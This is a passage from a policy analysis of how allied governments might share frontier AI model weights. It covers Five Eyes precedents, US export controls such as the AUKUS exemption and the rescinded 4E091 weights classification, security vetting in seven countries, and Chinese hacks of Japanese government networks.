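The old rule on withheld methods might be worth copying almost unchanged. A supplier could decline to share an unreleased model but agree to tell its partners that the model exists and what it can do. Partners would then have time to prepare their defences without holding a copy of the model that they could leak.

The Technical Cooperation Program may be a better model than UKUSA for sharing algorithmic secrets. It is a separate body, which grew out of a British–American declaration of 1957, through which the same five countries cooperate on defence research. That work looks more like joint AI research than a daily exchange of intercepted messages does.

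### What doesn't carry over

Intelligence partners depend on a continuing supply of new reports, which the supplier can stop. When the United States restricted New Zealand's access in 1985, New Zealand kept its old reports, but they soon lost most of their value. If New Zealand had held the weights of a frontier model, it could have kept using the model for as long as it liked. This makes having a copy attractive to the recipient, since a political quarrel can't take it away. The supplier could still refuse to provide the next model, but it could no longer discipline a partner by restricting access to the current one. Washington used that kind of discipline against New Zealand, the only one of the four cases in which it restricted a partner's access for years.

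A leak also harms codebreaking differently from the way it harms AI models. If an enemy learns that codebreakers are reading its messages, it changes its ciphers, as the Soviets did in 1948. The codebreakers lose their source, but they may notice that something has gone wrong. If someone steals a model's weights, the owner's copy still works exactly as before, so the owner may not find out until the thief uses the stolen copy.

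Compartments limited several of the losses above. Philby, Delisle and Snowden each took a great deal, but none had everything. The 1946 rules also allowed officials to give an urgent item to someone who wasn't indoctrinated, if they reworded it to hide the source. Nobody can divide or reword a weights file, and the closest substitute is a smaller or older model.

Model weights are easier to protect than intelligence reports only because they are so much larger. Delisle's method worked because a valuable report is a tiny file. A two-terabyte model would fill about 1.4 million floppy disks, so a limit on outgoing data protects it much better than it would protect a report, unless an insider can connect a portable drive.

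Ownership is a harder problem. UKUSA's founders controlled the intelligence they exchanged and tried to keep it from being used commercially. The 1946 rules forbid giving it to any person or office through which it might reach someone who could use it for commercial gain. The 1956 text allows such a release only if the other party consents in each case. A frontier model usually belongs to a company that built it for commercial gain, so the five governments could agree to share models and still have none to share until a developer consented or a law compelled one to. The founders did foresee a small version of this problem, in which an agency that received a device might have to pay royalties on it even though the agency that supplied it did not.

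The exchange was also reciprocal, which is hard to reproduce when American companies build the strongest models. Britain brought experienced codebreakers and listening posts around the world to the 1946 agreement. Today it can offer AISI's skill at testing, and other partners can offer data, sites, electricity and knowledge of their own networks. These are useful, but an American government can do without them for longer than its allies can do without American models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from the two companies to test. By 11 October the White House had reportedly reversed a block on British testing, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Eighty years of sharing signals intelligence had not given Britain a right to test American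 models that it could rely on.

### Using or widening the Five Eyes for AI

So far the five governments have used the partnership to discuss frontier models and warn about them, and have not announced any plan to hold them jointly. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 their officials warned that advanced AI was about to strengthen offensive hacking and called for urgent action. The heads of the countries' main cyber and security agencies signed the three-page statement, which described the threat as "months away, not years", according to The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*. Sharing warnings like this is what the partnership does best, because members give up little by sharing them and a leak would not reduce their value.

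The five countries' security ministers went somewhat further in Sydney in August. *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australia's Department of Home Affairs, 2026) commits them to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national AI exercises. An agreed list of such characteristics could serve the same purpose as the old code words, so that all five countries handled a dangerous model in the same way. But the ministers did not specify who would provide access, how soon or on what terms, and they made no commitment to share weights.

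The Five Eyes may not be the right group for sharing AI models. Its members have long experience of protecting one another's secrets, but it excludes France, home of Mistral, as well as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to the chip supply chain. The 2025 Blueprint's partnership of middle powers would draw on several of those countries and wouldn't depend on American leadership. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A scheme limited to G7 members would include Japan, France, Germany and Italy but exclude Australia and New Zealand, two of Washington's oldest intelligence partners.

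Japan, the country most often proposed as a sixth member, has been moving closer to the Five Eyes without joining. In August 2026 the Australian and Japanese defence ministers reported that they were expanding exchanges of information and operational insights, and that their national security officials were meeting more regularly to share assessments (Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Ministerial statement on enhancing Australia-Japan defence cooperation* (2026)). Japan's foreign ministry also plans secrecy rules modelled on those of the Five Eyes, which would reduce the number of people cleared to see secrets and the number of rooms that may hold them. It plans to spend about $92.5 million on secure communications in 2027. The information about the ministry's plans comes from a Moscow radio station citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei (Говорит Москва's *В МИДе Японии введут критерии секретности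 по образцу альянса «Пять глаз»*), so the details deserve some caution.

Chas Freeman, a retired American diplomat and former assistant secretary of defense, doubts that the Five Eyes will admit Japan. In Sputnik's *美国前外交官：日本不会被纳入“五眼联盟”情报圈* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, Freeman argues that the members have good reason to distrust Japan's counter-intelligence and information security, and would need to be sure that nothing they gave Tokyo could reach third parties. Moscow has an obvious interest in publicising this view, and one retired official can't speak for five governments. The objection is still serious, but it applies much more strongly to giving Japan a copy of a model than to giving it hosted access.

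## Which laws stop allies from handing over technology?

The law may require a supplier to get a licence before handing over a model, even to an ally it trusts. American law matters most because American companies build the strongest models and the United States still regulates its technology after it leaves the country.

### What American law counts as an export

The State Department controls exports of weapons and military data and know-how under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology, meaning civilian technology that also has military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. A general-purpose model such as o3 would normally fall under Commerce, while a model that a contractor had trained to guide missiles would fall under State.

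If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Korean engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to South Korea, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department considers only the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the regulation quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The State Department counts every citizenship a person holds or has held. State would therefore treat a Canadian engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen as both Canadian and Chinese, while Commerce would treat the same engineer as Canadian.

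Re-export rules still apply after technology leaves the country that controls it. A British company that receives controlled American technology may need American permission to send it to Japan, or to show it to a Japanese employee in London. These rules resemble originator control, but they carry criminal penalties and cover companies' property as well as governments' secrets.

A deemed export takes place only if the foreign national learns something about the technology itself. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily enough, and neither is the mere possibility of access. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code programmers write.

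Hosted access has traditionally fallen outside these controls because the user never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. For part of June 2026, however, Commerce treated access to two Anthropic models as an export. Just Security argues that current frontier models can probably generate information that the arms rules control, so a user abroad might obtain it just by asking, even if access to the model is not itself an export.

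An export licence also doesn't override a NOFORN ("no foreigners") marking. The marking belongs to the classification system, and lifting it requires the consent of the agency that supplied the information. If an American agency fine-tuned a model on NOFORN documents, it would probably have to treat the whole model as NOFORN, and an ally couldn't receive it even with a valid export licence. The agency could avoid this by keeping an unmodified copy for allies.

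### How AUKUS removed the need for most licences

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, their defence technology partnership, in September 2021. Its first pillar is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI. For the next three years, American companies needed licences for much of what the partners wanted to share. Congress changed the law in December 2023, and the State Department (2024) issued an exemption that took effect on 1 September 2024. The exemption lets approved organisations in the three countries exchange many military goods, data and services without applying for a licence each time.

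Congress made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to the American ones. Australia amended its defence trade law to create offences, much like those in the American rules, for supplying controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia and for passing on technology that had already left the country. Britain issued an open general licence, a standing permission for transfers to approved users in the other two countries. Australia therefore gained easier trade with two allies partly by restricting its dealings with other countries. A middle power that followed its example might find it easier to work with the United States but harder to work with partners Washington trusts less.

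American companies can use the exemption if they have registered with the State Department and remain eligible for licences. Australian and British companies have to apply, and the governments vet them. National government departments qualify without appearing on the list of approved users (DLA Piper, 2026), so AISI, part of a British ministry, should qualify too. The exemption covers a transaction only if every party is an approved user.

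The United States also keeps a list of excluded technologies that still need a licence or another exemption. It includes much missile technology and classified equipment for attacking satellites. The list also covers classified American advice on some classified intelligence equipment, even when the advice involves no American hardware or data. The State Department excludes this advice because it wants a say in how foreigners use American expertise. Algorithmic secrets are expertise too, so lifting restrictions on sharing model files wouldn't necessarily allow researchers to explain how they built the models.

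### What the exemption has achieved

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the exemption, reported that more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become approved users by the end of 2025. The department also checked three months of licence requests for the two countries, and about 18% involved excluded technology. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, within Congress's limits of 30 or 45 days.

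The 18% doesn't show how much trade the exemption has freed, because a company that uses the exemption no longer files a request. It also counts a request for a spare part the same as one for a sonar design. The other 82% of requests are more revealing, because the excluded list doesn't explain them. Some probably involved a party that wasn't an approved user, and some exporters may prefer the certainty of a licence. A 16.6-day delay hardly matters for a submarine that takes years to build, but it could matter a great deal for a model that an ally needs urgently for cyber defence.

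The department refused to extend the exemption to Canada, which has its own older exemption on different terms. It also rejected a proposal to let the three countries pass unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners under a standing licence. An item sent to Britain under the exemption therefore still needs American authorisation before it can go on to New Zealand. The department did add a separate exemption for supplying the three countries' own forces abroad. Australia and Britain also keep lists of excluded items, and the department expects the three lists will never match perfectly.

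Under the second pillar, the partners have exchanged small, specialised AI models. In April 2023 they ran a trial in England in which drones and ground vehicles found and tracked military targets. The British government reported that the teams retrained models during flight and swapped them between countries. Later that year the three defence ministers announced shared algorithms for processing underwater sound data on their patrol aircraft. The trial took place more than a year before the exemption began, so the old rules didn't stop the governments from sharing models by special arrangement. The exemption is more useful for routine exchanges between companies. The 2024 rule also removed certain drone flight-control systems from the missile entry on the excluded list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). That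 change should help with further work of this kind.

The exemption does little to help allies share commercial frontier models, because it is part of the arms export rules. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department separately dropped most of its dual-use licence requirements for Australia and Britain.

### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put model weights on the dual-use control list for the first time. The new classification, 4E091, was part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule and covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

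Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control left out models with published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model if rivals can download an equally good one for free.

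The rule required a licence worldwide but treated 18 listed allies much more favourably than other countries, whose applications BIS would normally have refused. The list included Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea but only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a joint European project would have included both listed and unlisted countries.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also covered weights produced abroad in a facility whose main equipment included controlled chips, and fine-tuning the model didn't change its status. If the middle powers had trained a closed frontier model on Nvidia chips, they could have needed American permission to share it among themselves. That requirement would have undermined the Blueprint's aim of depending less on Washington.

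BIS never put the rule into operation. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed 4E091.

### The law at the end of 2026

With 4E091 gone, American dual-use law has no classification specifically for model weights. Embargoes and bans on particular users still apply to unpublished weights, but a company probably doesn't need a licence to send these weights to most allies.

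BIS can impose a new licence requirement on any one company immediately and without public consultation by sending it an "is informed" letter, as Lawfare explains. A government planning a joint project over several years would have little protection against such a letter. The voluntary system for reviewing new models that the White House ordered in June 2026 creates no duty to obtain a licence, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). However, the administration had not published the detailed framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments.

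The end of 4E091 also reopened the question of how the law classifies weights. The E marked them as technology, which the deemed-export rule covers. But weights are run by a computer and can't be read by people, so they also resemble object code, which the rule excludes. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Until BIS or a court decides, that seems the safer assumption for a company with foreign staff.

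American law also applies to allied data centres that use controlled chips. Under the November rule, they need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. An allied project that rented out spare capacity to recover some of its costs would have to identify its customers' parent companies.

### A worked example

Suppose Canadian, South Korean and British researchers in Toronto want to fine-tune a closed American model. Their Indian colleague is in Canada on a temporary work permit. The developer agrees to send them the weights, and they plan to send the fine-tuned model to Seoul and London.

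| Step | How American law probably treats it | Who might have to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to Toronto | Export to Canada | BIS |
| The Korean and British researchers work with the weights | Re-exports to South Korea and Britain | BIS |
| The Indian researcher works with the weights | Re-export to India | BIS |
| The team sends the fine-tuned model to Seoul and London | Re-exports, since the model is still largely American | BIS, and Canada if its own controls cover the model |
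| Seoul passes its copy to another country | Re-export | BIS, and South Korea if its own controls cover the model |
| The team uses the model on the developer's computers instead | Traditionally not an export | Normally only the developer |

Today BIS would probably not require a licence for any of these steps unless it had sent the developer a letter about the model. The developer's contract might well be stricter than the law. If BIS did require a licence, it could approve the other three nationalities and refuse the Indian researcher, and the team would then have to keep that researcher away from the weights. If the researcher became a permanent resident of Canada, BIS would treat them as Canadian.

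The team could avoid most of these problems by starting from a published model, because the dual-use rules don't cover published technology. Even under the 2025 rule, it could have kept its own version private without that version being controlled, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. At the same speed as before, 1,000 H100s would need about two years to reach 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

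A military model would be much harder to share. If an American contractor had trained the model on controlled weapons data, the State Department's rules would apply. The contractor might be able to send a copy to an approved user in London under the AUKUS exemption, but not to the joint project in Toronto. For that it would need a licence or another exemption that covered all three countries and the Indian researcher. Congress requires fast decisions on exports to Canada, Britain and Australia, but not to South Korea, so the Korean members might have to wait longest. If the data were classified, everyone on the team would also need a security clearance that the United States accepted.

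## Does one country's security clearance count in another?

Other governments can accept one country's security clearance as evidence that a person has been vetted, but the clearance gives that person no right to see secrets abroad. If Britain sends a vetted engineer to an American laboratory, the Americans can fully accept the British vetting and still refuse to show the engineer a model. A joint AI laboratory would have to rely on several national vetting systems, which differ in whom they will consider and how long they take.

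### How governments vet people

In most allied countries, a person can apply for a clearance only if an employer or agency sponsors them for a post that needs one. The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators compare the answers with police, credit and intelligence records. For higher clearance levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

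An official then judges how likely the person is to leak secrets. In Japan, the official must consider whether the person might leak on purpose, give in to pressure or make a careless mistake, according to the rules reprinted in the Cabinet Office's (2026) first annual report on the newer clearance law. If doubts remain after a full investigation, the official must refuse clearance.

The table compares seven countries at the levels closest to Secret and Top Secret.

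| Country | Levels | Who investigates and who decides | Nationality | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Secret, Top Secret | Usually one defence agency does both | Citizens, with rare exceptions; a second citizenship is no automatic bar | Continuous checks |
| United Kingdom | Security Check, Developed Vetting | A central body investigates; some employers make their own decision | No general bar on dual or foreign nationals, but applicants usually need years of UK residence | Usually 10 or 7 years |
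| Canada | Secret, Top Secret | The department and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service investigate; the head of the department decides | No general bar on dual nationals | Usually 10 or 5 years |
| Australia | Negative Vetting 1 and 2 | A central agency does both | Citizens, unless the sponsor obtains a waiver | Usually 10 or 7 years |
| Japan | One clearance under the 2013 secrecy law | The agency that holds the secrets does both | Officials examine the nationality of relatives | 5 years |
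| South Korea | Grade II, Grade I | The National Intelligence Service investigates; the head of the agency decides | The government may keep dual nationals out of sensitive posts | Ends with the post |
| Germany | Extended screening, with field enquiries for the top level | Domestic intelligence investigates; the responsible agency or ministry decides | No general bar on dual nationals, but ties to listed states count against applicants | Usually 10 years |

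The American agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to a DCSA fact sheet (2025).

Even where a second passport is acceptable, relatives abroad can cause problems. Checks under Japan's newer law cover the present and past nationalities of an applicant's spouse, parents, children, siblings, in-laws and anyone else in the household. Sanseito, a Japanese political party, has proposed adding the applicant's own nationality and foreign ties to the older law's list of checks.

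The United States has mostly replaced periodic reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official records alert security staff to new problems. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) notes that the alerts still turn up problems that nobody had reported. This is an advantage for AI work, where a check when Linwei Ding joined Google would have missed the Chinese company he founded later. Under a ten-year clearance, officials might not have looked again unless somebody had raised a concern.

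### How long vetting takes

Figures for three of the countries allow a rough comparison.

| Country | Near Secret | Near Top Secret | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (contractors) | 197 days | 243 days | Average from start to decision |
| United Kingdom | 25 days | 95 days | Target |
| Australia | 70 business days | 105 business days | Median over the past year |

American figures for clearance times depend heavily on whom officials count. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits and differ considerably from the averages for contractors. The Performance Accountability Council puts top-level investigations at 60 days, but it counts only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out the time officials take to decide. For contractors,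 the group most like an AI company's staff, ClearanceJobs breaks the 243 days into 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the longest stage.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), the source for Britain's targets, found that the central vetting body was missing them badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of its top-level cases on time. By April 2026 it was meeting its targets, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence: Vetting* (2026), but the minister declined to give detailed figures. The targets don't always cover the whole wait. Britain's nuclear regulator makes its own decision after the central checks, and aims to do so within a further 95 days, according to ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024).

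Security vetting in Australia has slowed. The median time for a Negative Vetting 1 clearance was 53 business days in the financial year 2025–26, but AGSVA (2026), the Australian vetting agency, reports 70 for the 12 months to late November. Positive Vetting, the agency's highest level, takes 184 business days, or 84 for priority cases. A government could probably get its AI researchers vetted sooner by prioritising them, though other applicants would then wait longer.

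About 80% of people who go through American vetting can start work after a preliminary decision. Such decisions would be less useful in an alliance. For example, an interim Secret clearance doesn't normally allow access to NATO secrets.

### What another government recognises

Recognition of a foreign clearance normally depends on a general security agreement, a treaty in which two states promise to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. The agreement usually matches the two countries' classification levels, so Germany's *Geheim* and South Korea's Grade II both correspond to Secret. It also requires anyone who handles the other side's information to have a suitable clearance and a need to know.

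The levels don't always match. Britain and Australia no longer use Confidential, so they have to decide whether to protect a partner's Confidential papers more or less strictly than the partner does. Clearances that look equal may also give their holders different access at home. A British Security Check allows occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material, while an American Secret clearance does not.

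To work at a foreign site, a person needs a visit request as well as a clearance certificate. Their government sends the request to the host, often weeks ahead, with the visitor's identity, nationality, clearance level, purpose and dates. The host checks that the visit fits an approved project and decides what the visitor may see. A request can often cover repeated visits for up to a year, which would suit a joint laboratory, but a researcher who moved to a different project might need a new one.

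A company's site also needs a facility clearance, which is a government's decision that secrets may be kept or worked on there. The government first checks the company's owners, managers and storage. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency aims, in 90% of cases, to finish these checks, including those on foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. If foreign owners pose a risk, the company may have to limit their influence before it can start work.

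NATO clearances are a partial exception. Each member vets its own citizens under the alliance's common minimum rules and certifies them for NATO information. The certificate is valid across the alliance, though access still requires a need to know. Japan, South Korea and Australia aren't members, so a laboratory that included them couldn't simply adopt the scheme.

Clearances don't always move easily even within one country. When a vetted person changes jobs inside the US Department of War, DCSA takes about two days to approve the transfer. Under Japan's newer law, a second agency can reuse an earlier investigation but has to make its own decision. An agency that won't accept another domestic agency's judgement is unlikely to accept a foreign agency's automatically.

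### Japan's two systems

Japan had a clearance system well before 2024. Its Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets, passed in 2013 and enforced from the following year, covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Company staff can obtain clearance if they need these secrets for government work, but they accounted for only 1,877 of the 64,939 assessments in 2025, or about 3%, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2026). Officials rejected five people that year.

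This left a gap for companies whose work was sensitive but fell outside the four fields. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Remaining Challenges for Operationalizing Japan’s Information Security Legislation* describes the concern that Japanese firms sometimes need cleared staff to join international research or bid for foreign governments' contracts. In May 2024 parliament passed a second law to cover "critical economic security information", which is mainly about essential services and the supply of important goods. The law took effect on 16 May 2025.

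Under the new law, the Cabinet Office usually investigates on the prime minister's behalf, and the head of the agency concerned decides whether to grant clearance. The applicant must consent to the investigation, which covers links to espionage or sabotage, criminal and disciplinary records, past mishandling of information, drugs, mental illness, drinking and finances. A clearance lasts up to ten years, twice as long as under the 2013 law.

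A company can't use Japan's clearance system just to make its staff more attractive to foreign partners. An agency that holds designated information must first decide that the company needs it, certify that the company can protect it, and sign a contract with the company. An AI firm's own weights would not qualify for designation just because they were valuable. If a foreign government gave Japan weights for a joint project, the Japanese government might be able to designate them, since the rules expressly cover some information from international research on innovative technology. But the technology would have to concern essential services or supplies, and the foreign government would have to protect the information to a comparable standard.

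By the end of 2025, agencies had asked the Cabinet Office to investigate 217 officials under the new law, and 18 had received clearances. No company had obtained certification, and no company employee had undergone an assessment. These figures cover only the first seven and a half months, and until mid-May 2026 agency heads could let chosen officials handle the protected information without the new clearance. But a partner that wants to work with Japanese companies can't yet learn much from the system's record.

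Foreign governments have shown some trust. Japan's foreign ministry has used the new law to protect information on quantum technology that it received from abroad. Formal recognition of the clearance would go further, and would require a partner to agree that a new or existing security agreement covers the new category.

The clearance level is also a problem. Japanese officials generally treat the new category as close to Confidential, and secrets under the 2013 law as Secret or Top Secret. If the United States classified a model as Secret, the new clearance would probably not be enough, and the 2013 law might not cover a model built for commercial use. The government has drafted a revision that would add economic security to the 2013 law's scope and introduce continuous checks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets*. A joint AI project would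 probably benefit more from that change than from hundreds of clearances at the lower level.

Partners will also look at how people handle secrets after vetting. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat mishandled 9,424 sets of documents containing designated secrets in 2025, for example by leaving them in office drawers instead of safes, according to Jiji Press' *Improper Handling of Secrets Found at Cabinet Secretariat* (2026).

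### A laboratory of 300 people

Suppose the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea each send 50 people to a joint laboratory in Britain. The six governments have agreed to treat the model there as Secret. AI laboratories recruit worldwide, so some of the people each country sends won't be its citizens. The numbers below are invented, but the mix is plausible.

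| Staff | Number | Who could vet them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of one member state who have lived there for ten years | 165 | Their own government | Nearly all get clearance |
| Citizens of one member state who have lived elsewhere for much of that time | 45 | Their own government, using foreign records | Most get clearance, but later |
| Citizens of two member states | 20 | Either government | Most get clearance, once the two agree who vets them |
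| Citizens of one member state and an outside country | 25 | The member state | Depends on the person and the other country |
| Citizens of outside countries only | 45 | Often nobody | Most can't work on the model |

If 15 of the 25 people with an outside citizenship get clearance and nobody in the last row does, 245 people remain. Some will refuse vetting. Five of the 217 Japanese officials declined or withdrew their consent, and the same rate here would remove about six people, leaving 239. AI researchers might well refuse more often than civil servants, because clearance can limit what they publish and require them to report foreign travel.

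Of the 61 people excluded, 45 are ruled out before anyone assesses their reliability. Britain might vet some of them if they had lived there long enough. But the United States could still withhold American information from them, since originator control normally covers citizens of third countries too. Even if the secrecy rules allowed them access, the laboratory might need an export licence covering their nationality.

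The American applicants might also delay everyone else. If all 300 people applied on the same day, a typical Australian would have an answer in about 14 weeks and a British applicant perhaps sooner, but the American average is six and a half months. Many people would wait longer than these figures, and visit requests would add to the delay. A director who wanted nearly everyone in place would be wise to allow a year, and the laboratory might want to work on a newer model by then.

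The sensible response is to give fewer people access to the weights. If 60 people ran the protected machines and the other 240 worked on published models, the laboratory could fill the 60 posts from those who already had clearance. But it would have to keep algorithmic secrets from most of its researchers, who are used to discussing failed experiments informally. That might slow the research more than the vetting would.

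### Should allies adopt a common standard?

A common standard could mean that all six governments make the same minimum checks and accept one another's results, much as NATO members do. A more ambitious version would create a joint body whose decisions bind all six. Either would spare researchers repeated vetting and make it harder for a careless government to admit people whom the others would reject.

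Privacy is a serious objection, because vetting files contain details of people's debts, illnesses and families. Japan's new system already had a small lapse in September 2025, when its nuclear regulator sent the Cabinet Office a list that included the name and birth date of someone who had refused vetting. With six governments involved, such mistakes would be more likely and harder to correct. Governments could exchange only the result of each vetting, but their partners would then have to trust the investigation without seeing the file. Joint inspections of how each country vets people would help, and inspectors could review sample files with the names removed.

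Vetting is also harder on people with family in countries such as China or Iran. A common standard could help them if it required officials to assess actual ties and explain refusals, but it could hurt them if the strictest government insisted on its own exclusions as a condition of joining. The effect on recruitment would depend heavily on which happened, because researchers who expected rejection or years of suspicion could easily find well-paid jobs that required no clearance.

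Governments will be most reluctant to give up the final decision. Suppose each of the other five governments keeps a veto over every candidate and independently rejects 2%. A candidate then has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of getting past all five, so the laboratory loses another 23 of its 239 people. The loss would be smaller if the governments objected to the same candidates, but each could still cause delays.

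A workable compromise would leave the decision with the candidate's own government and give the others 30 days to object, with reasons. A supplier could still withhold a particular model, so every government could keep control of its secrets. This would help the 45 people without a member state's citizenship only if the governments also agreed to vet long-term residents and share information with them.

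## Why has Washington hesitated to share secrets with Japan?

Vetting people doesn't protect secrets from hackers. American officials say that in autumn 2020 the NSA discovered Chinese military hackers inside Japan's classified defence networks. The United States kept sharing secrets with Japan, but later warned that it might share some data more slowly until Japan secured its systems. If Japan asked for a copy of a frontier model, American officials would worry that hackers could also get into the systems where Japan stored it.

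### The breach of 2020

Nearly all the details of the hack come from an August 2023 Washington Post investigation, which Stars and Stripes (2023) reprinted. The Post interviewed a dozen current and former American and Japanese officials, who spoke anonymously. Three former senior American officials said the hackers had deep, lasting access and seemed to want anything they could find, including military plans and assessments of Japan's weaknesses.

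Paul Nakasone, who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, hurried to Tokyo with Matthew Pottinger, Donald Trump's deputy national security adviser. They briefed the defence minister, who was alarmed enough to have them brief the prime minister too. The Japanese said they would look into it. The hackers were still in the networks when Joe Biden's new administration turned to the problem in early 2021.

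Cyber Command offered to send a team to measure the damage and start removing the Chinese software, as it had done for Ukraine and Lithuania. Japanese officials didn't want another country's military on their networks. As a compromise, the two governments agreed that Japanese companies would look for weaknesses, and American specialists would review the results and advise on repairs. That autumn, Washington obtained new information that the breach was severe and that Japan had made little progress in closing it.

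In November 2021 Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, led a small delegation to Tokyo. She couldn't explain how the United States knew about the hackers in Japan's networks without exposing its sources. She hinted that the Americans weren't in the networks themselves, but some Japanese remained suspicious, with good reason, since WikiLeaks had revealed in 2015 that the NSA had spied on 35 Japanese targets, including cabinet members.

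Washington was therefore asking Japan to open its most secret systems to the United States, which had spied on it, based on evidence Japan couldn't check. Japan's caution was reasonable, though it probably gave the hackers more time. A supplier that wanted to inspect an ally's machines before sending it a model would be making a similar request. The 2021 compromise is an obvious template for such inspections, but it worked slowly.

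Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, indicated to Tokyo that weak network security could delay the data-sharing needed for advanced military operations. This message was mild compared with the treatment of New Zealand, which lost access to much American intelligence in 1985.

Japan's government responded to the Post's report by saying it had not confirmed any leak of defence ministry secrets through a cyberattack. Yasukazu Hamada, the defence minister, said he knew of no effect on the armed forces' operations. Neither statement ruled out an intrusion, and a government that couldn't tell what the hackers had taken could truthfully have said the same.

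### Other breaches before and after

American officials had worried for decades about Japan's ability to keep secrets. Soviet intelligence officers called Japan a "spy heaven", according to Richard Samuels, an MIT political scientist whom the Post interviewed. In 2000 an American study group that included Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye found that the United States shared far less intelligence with Japan than with its NATO partners. The group urged Japan to pass a stronger secrecy law, which Japan did in 2013.

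The best-known leak before that law involved Aegis, the American system that warships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. In January 2007 Japanese police found secret Aegis data in a naval petty officer's home while investigating his Chinese wife's immigration status. Naval personnel had been copying the files from one another for years. Police traced the files to an officer who had worked on the navy's software, and a court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In August 2007 Japan and the United States signed a general security agreement covering military information.

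The evidence for the later breaches varies a good deal.

| Breach | What Japanese authorities have confirmed | What comes from anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis data, 2007 | Naval personnel copied secret files without permission | None of the main facts |
| Defence networks, 2020 | No leak of secrets | Chinese military hackers had deep access to classified systems |
| Foreign ministry, 2020 | No leak of secrets | Chinese hackers got into the system for diplomatic telegrams |
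| Government cybersecurity centre, 2022–23 | Some email may have leaked over about eight months | The hackers worked for the Chinese state |
| Space agency, from 2023 | Several attacks, including unauthorised access | None of the main facts |

Japan's cybersecurity centre, which advised the rest of the government on keeping hackers out, disclosed a breach of its systems in August 2023, a few days before the Post's report. The foreign ministry case became public in February 2024, when the newspaper Yomiuri reported that Washington had warned Tokyo about it.

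Japan's space agency, JAXA, shut down the affected networks and checked that they held no classified information about rockets, satellites or national security, according to ABC News' *Japan's space agency was hit by multiple cyberattacks*. The police later connected one of the attacks to MirrorFace, a group they suspect of links to China. The group sent emails with subject lines such as "Japan-U.S. alliance" and exploited flaws in the software staff use to connect remotely, according to ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data*.

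The breaches that Japan has confirmed since 2020 involve email and research networks. The allegation that matters most to an ally, that hackers reached classified defence systems, still depends on anonymous officials. I think it is probably true, because several of them told the Post a consistent story, and it also quoted Nakasone and the prime minister's press secretary by name without reporting that either disputed it.

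### Why the networks were weak

Nobody in the Japanese government was responsible for all of its networks. Each ministry ran its own, and the cybersecurity centre could advise ministries but had little power to compel them. The police investigated crimes, while the armed forces' cyber unit defended only military systems. When a foreign government reported a breach, no single official could order everyone to fix it.

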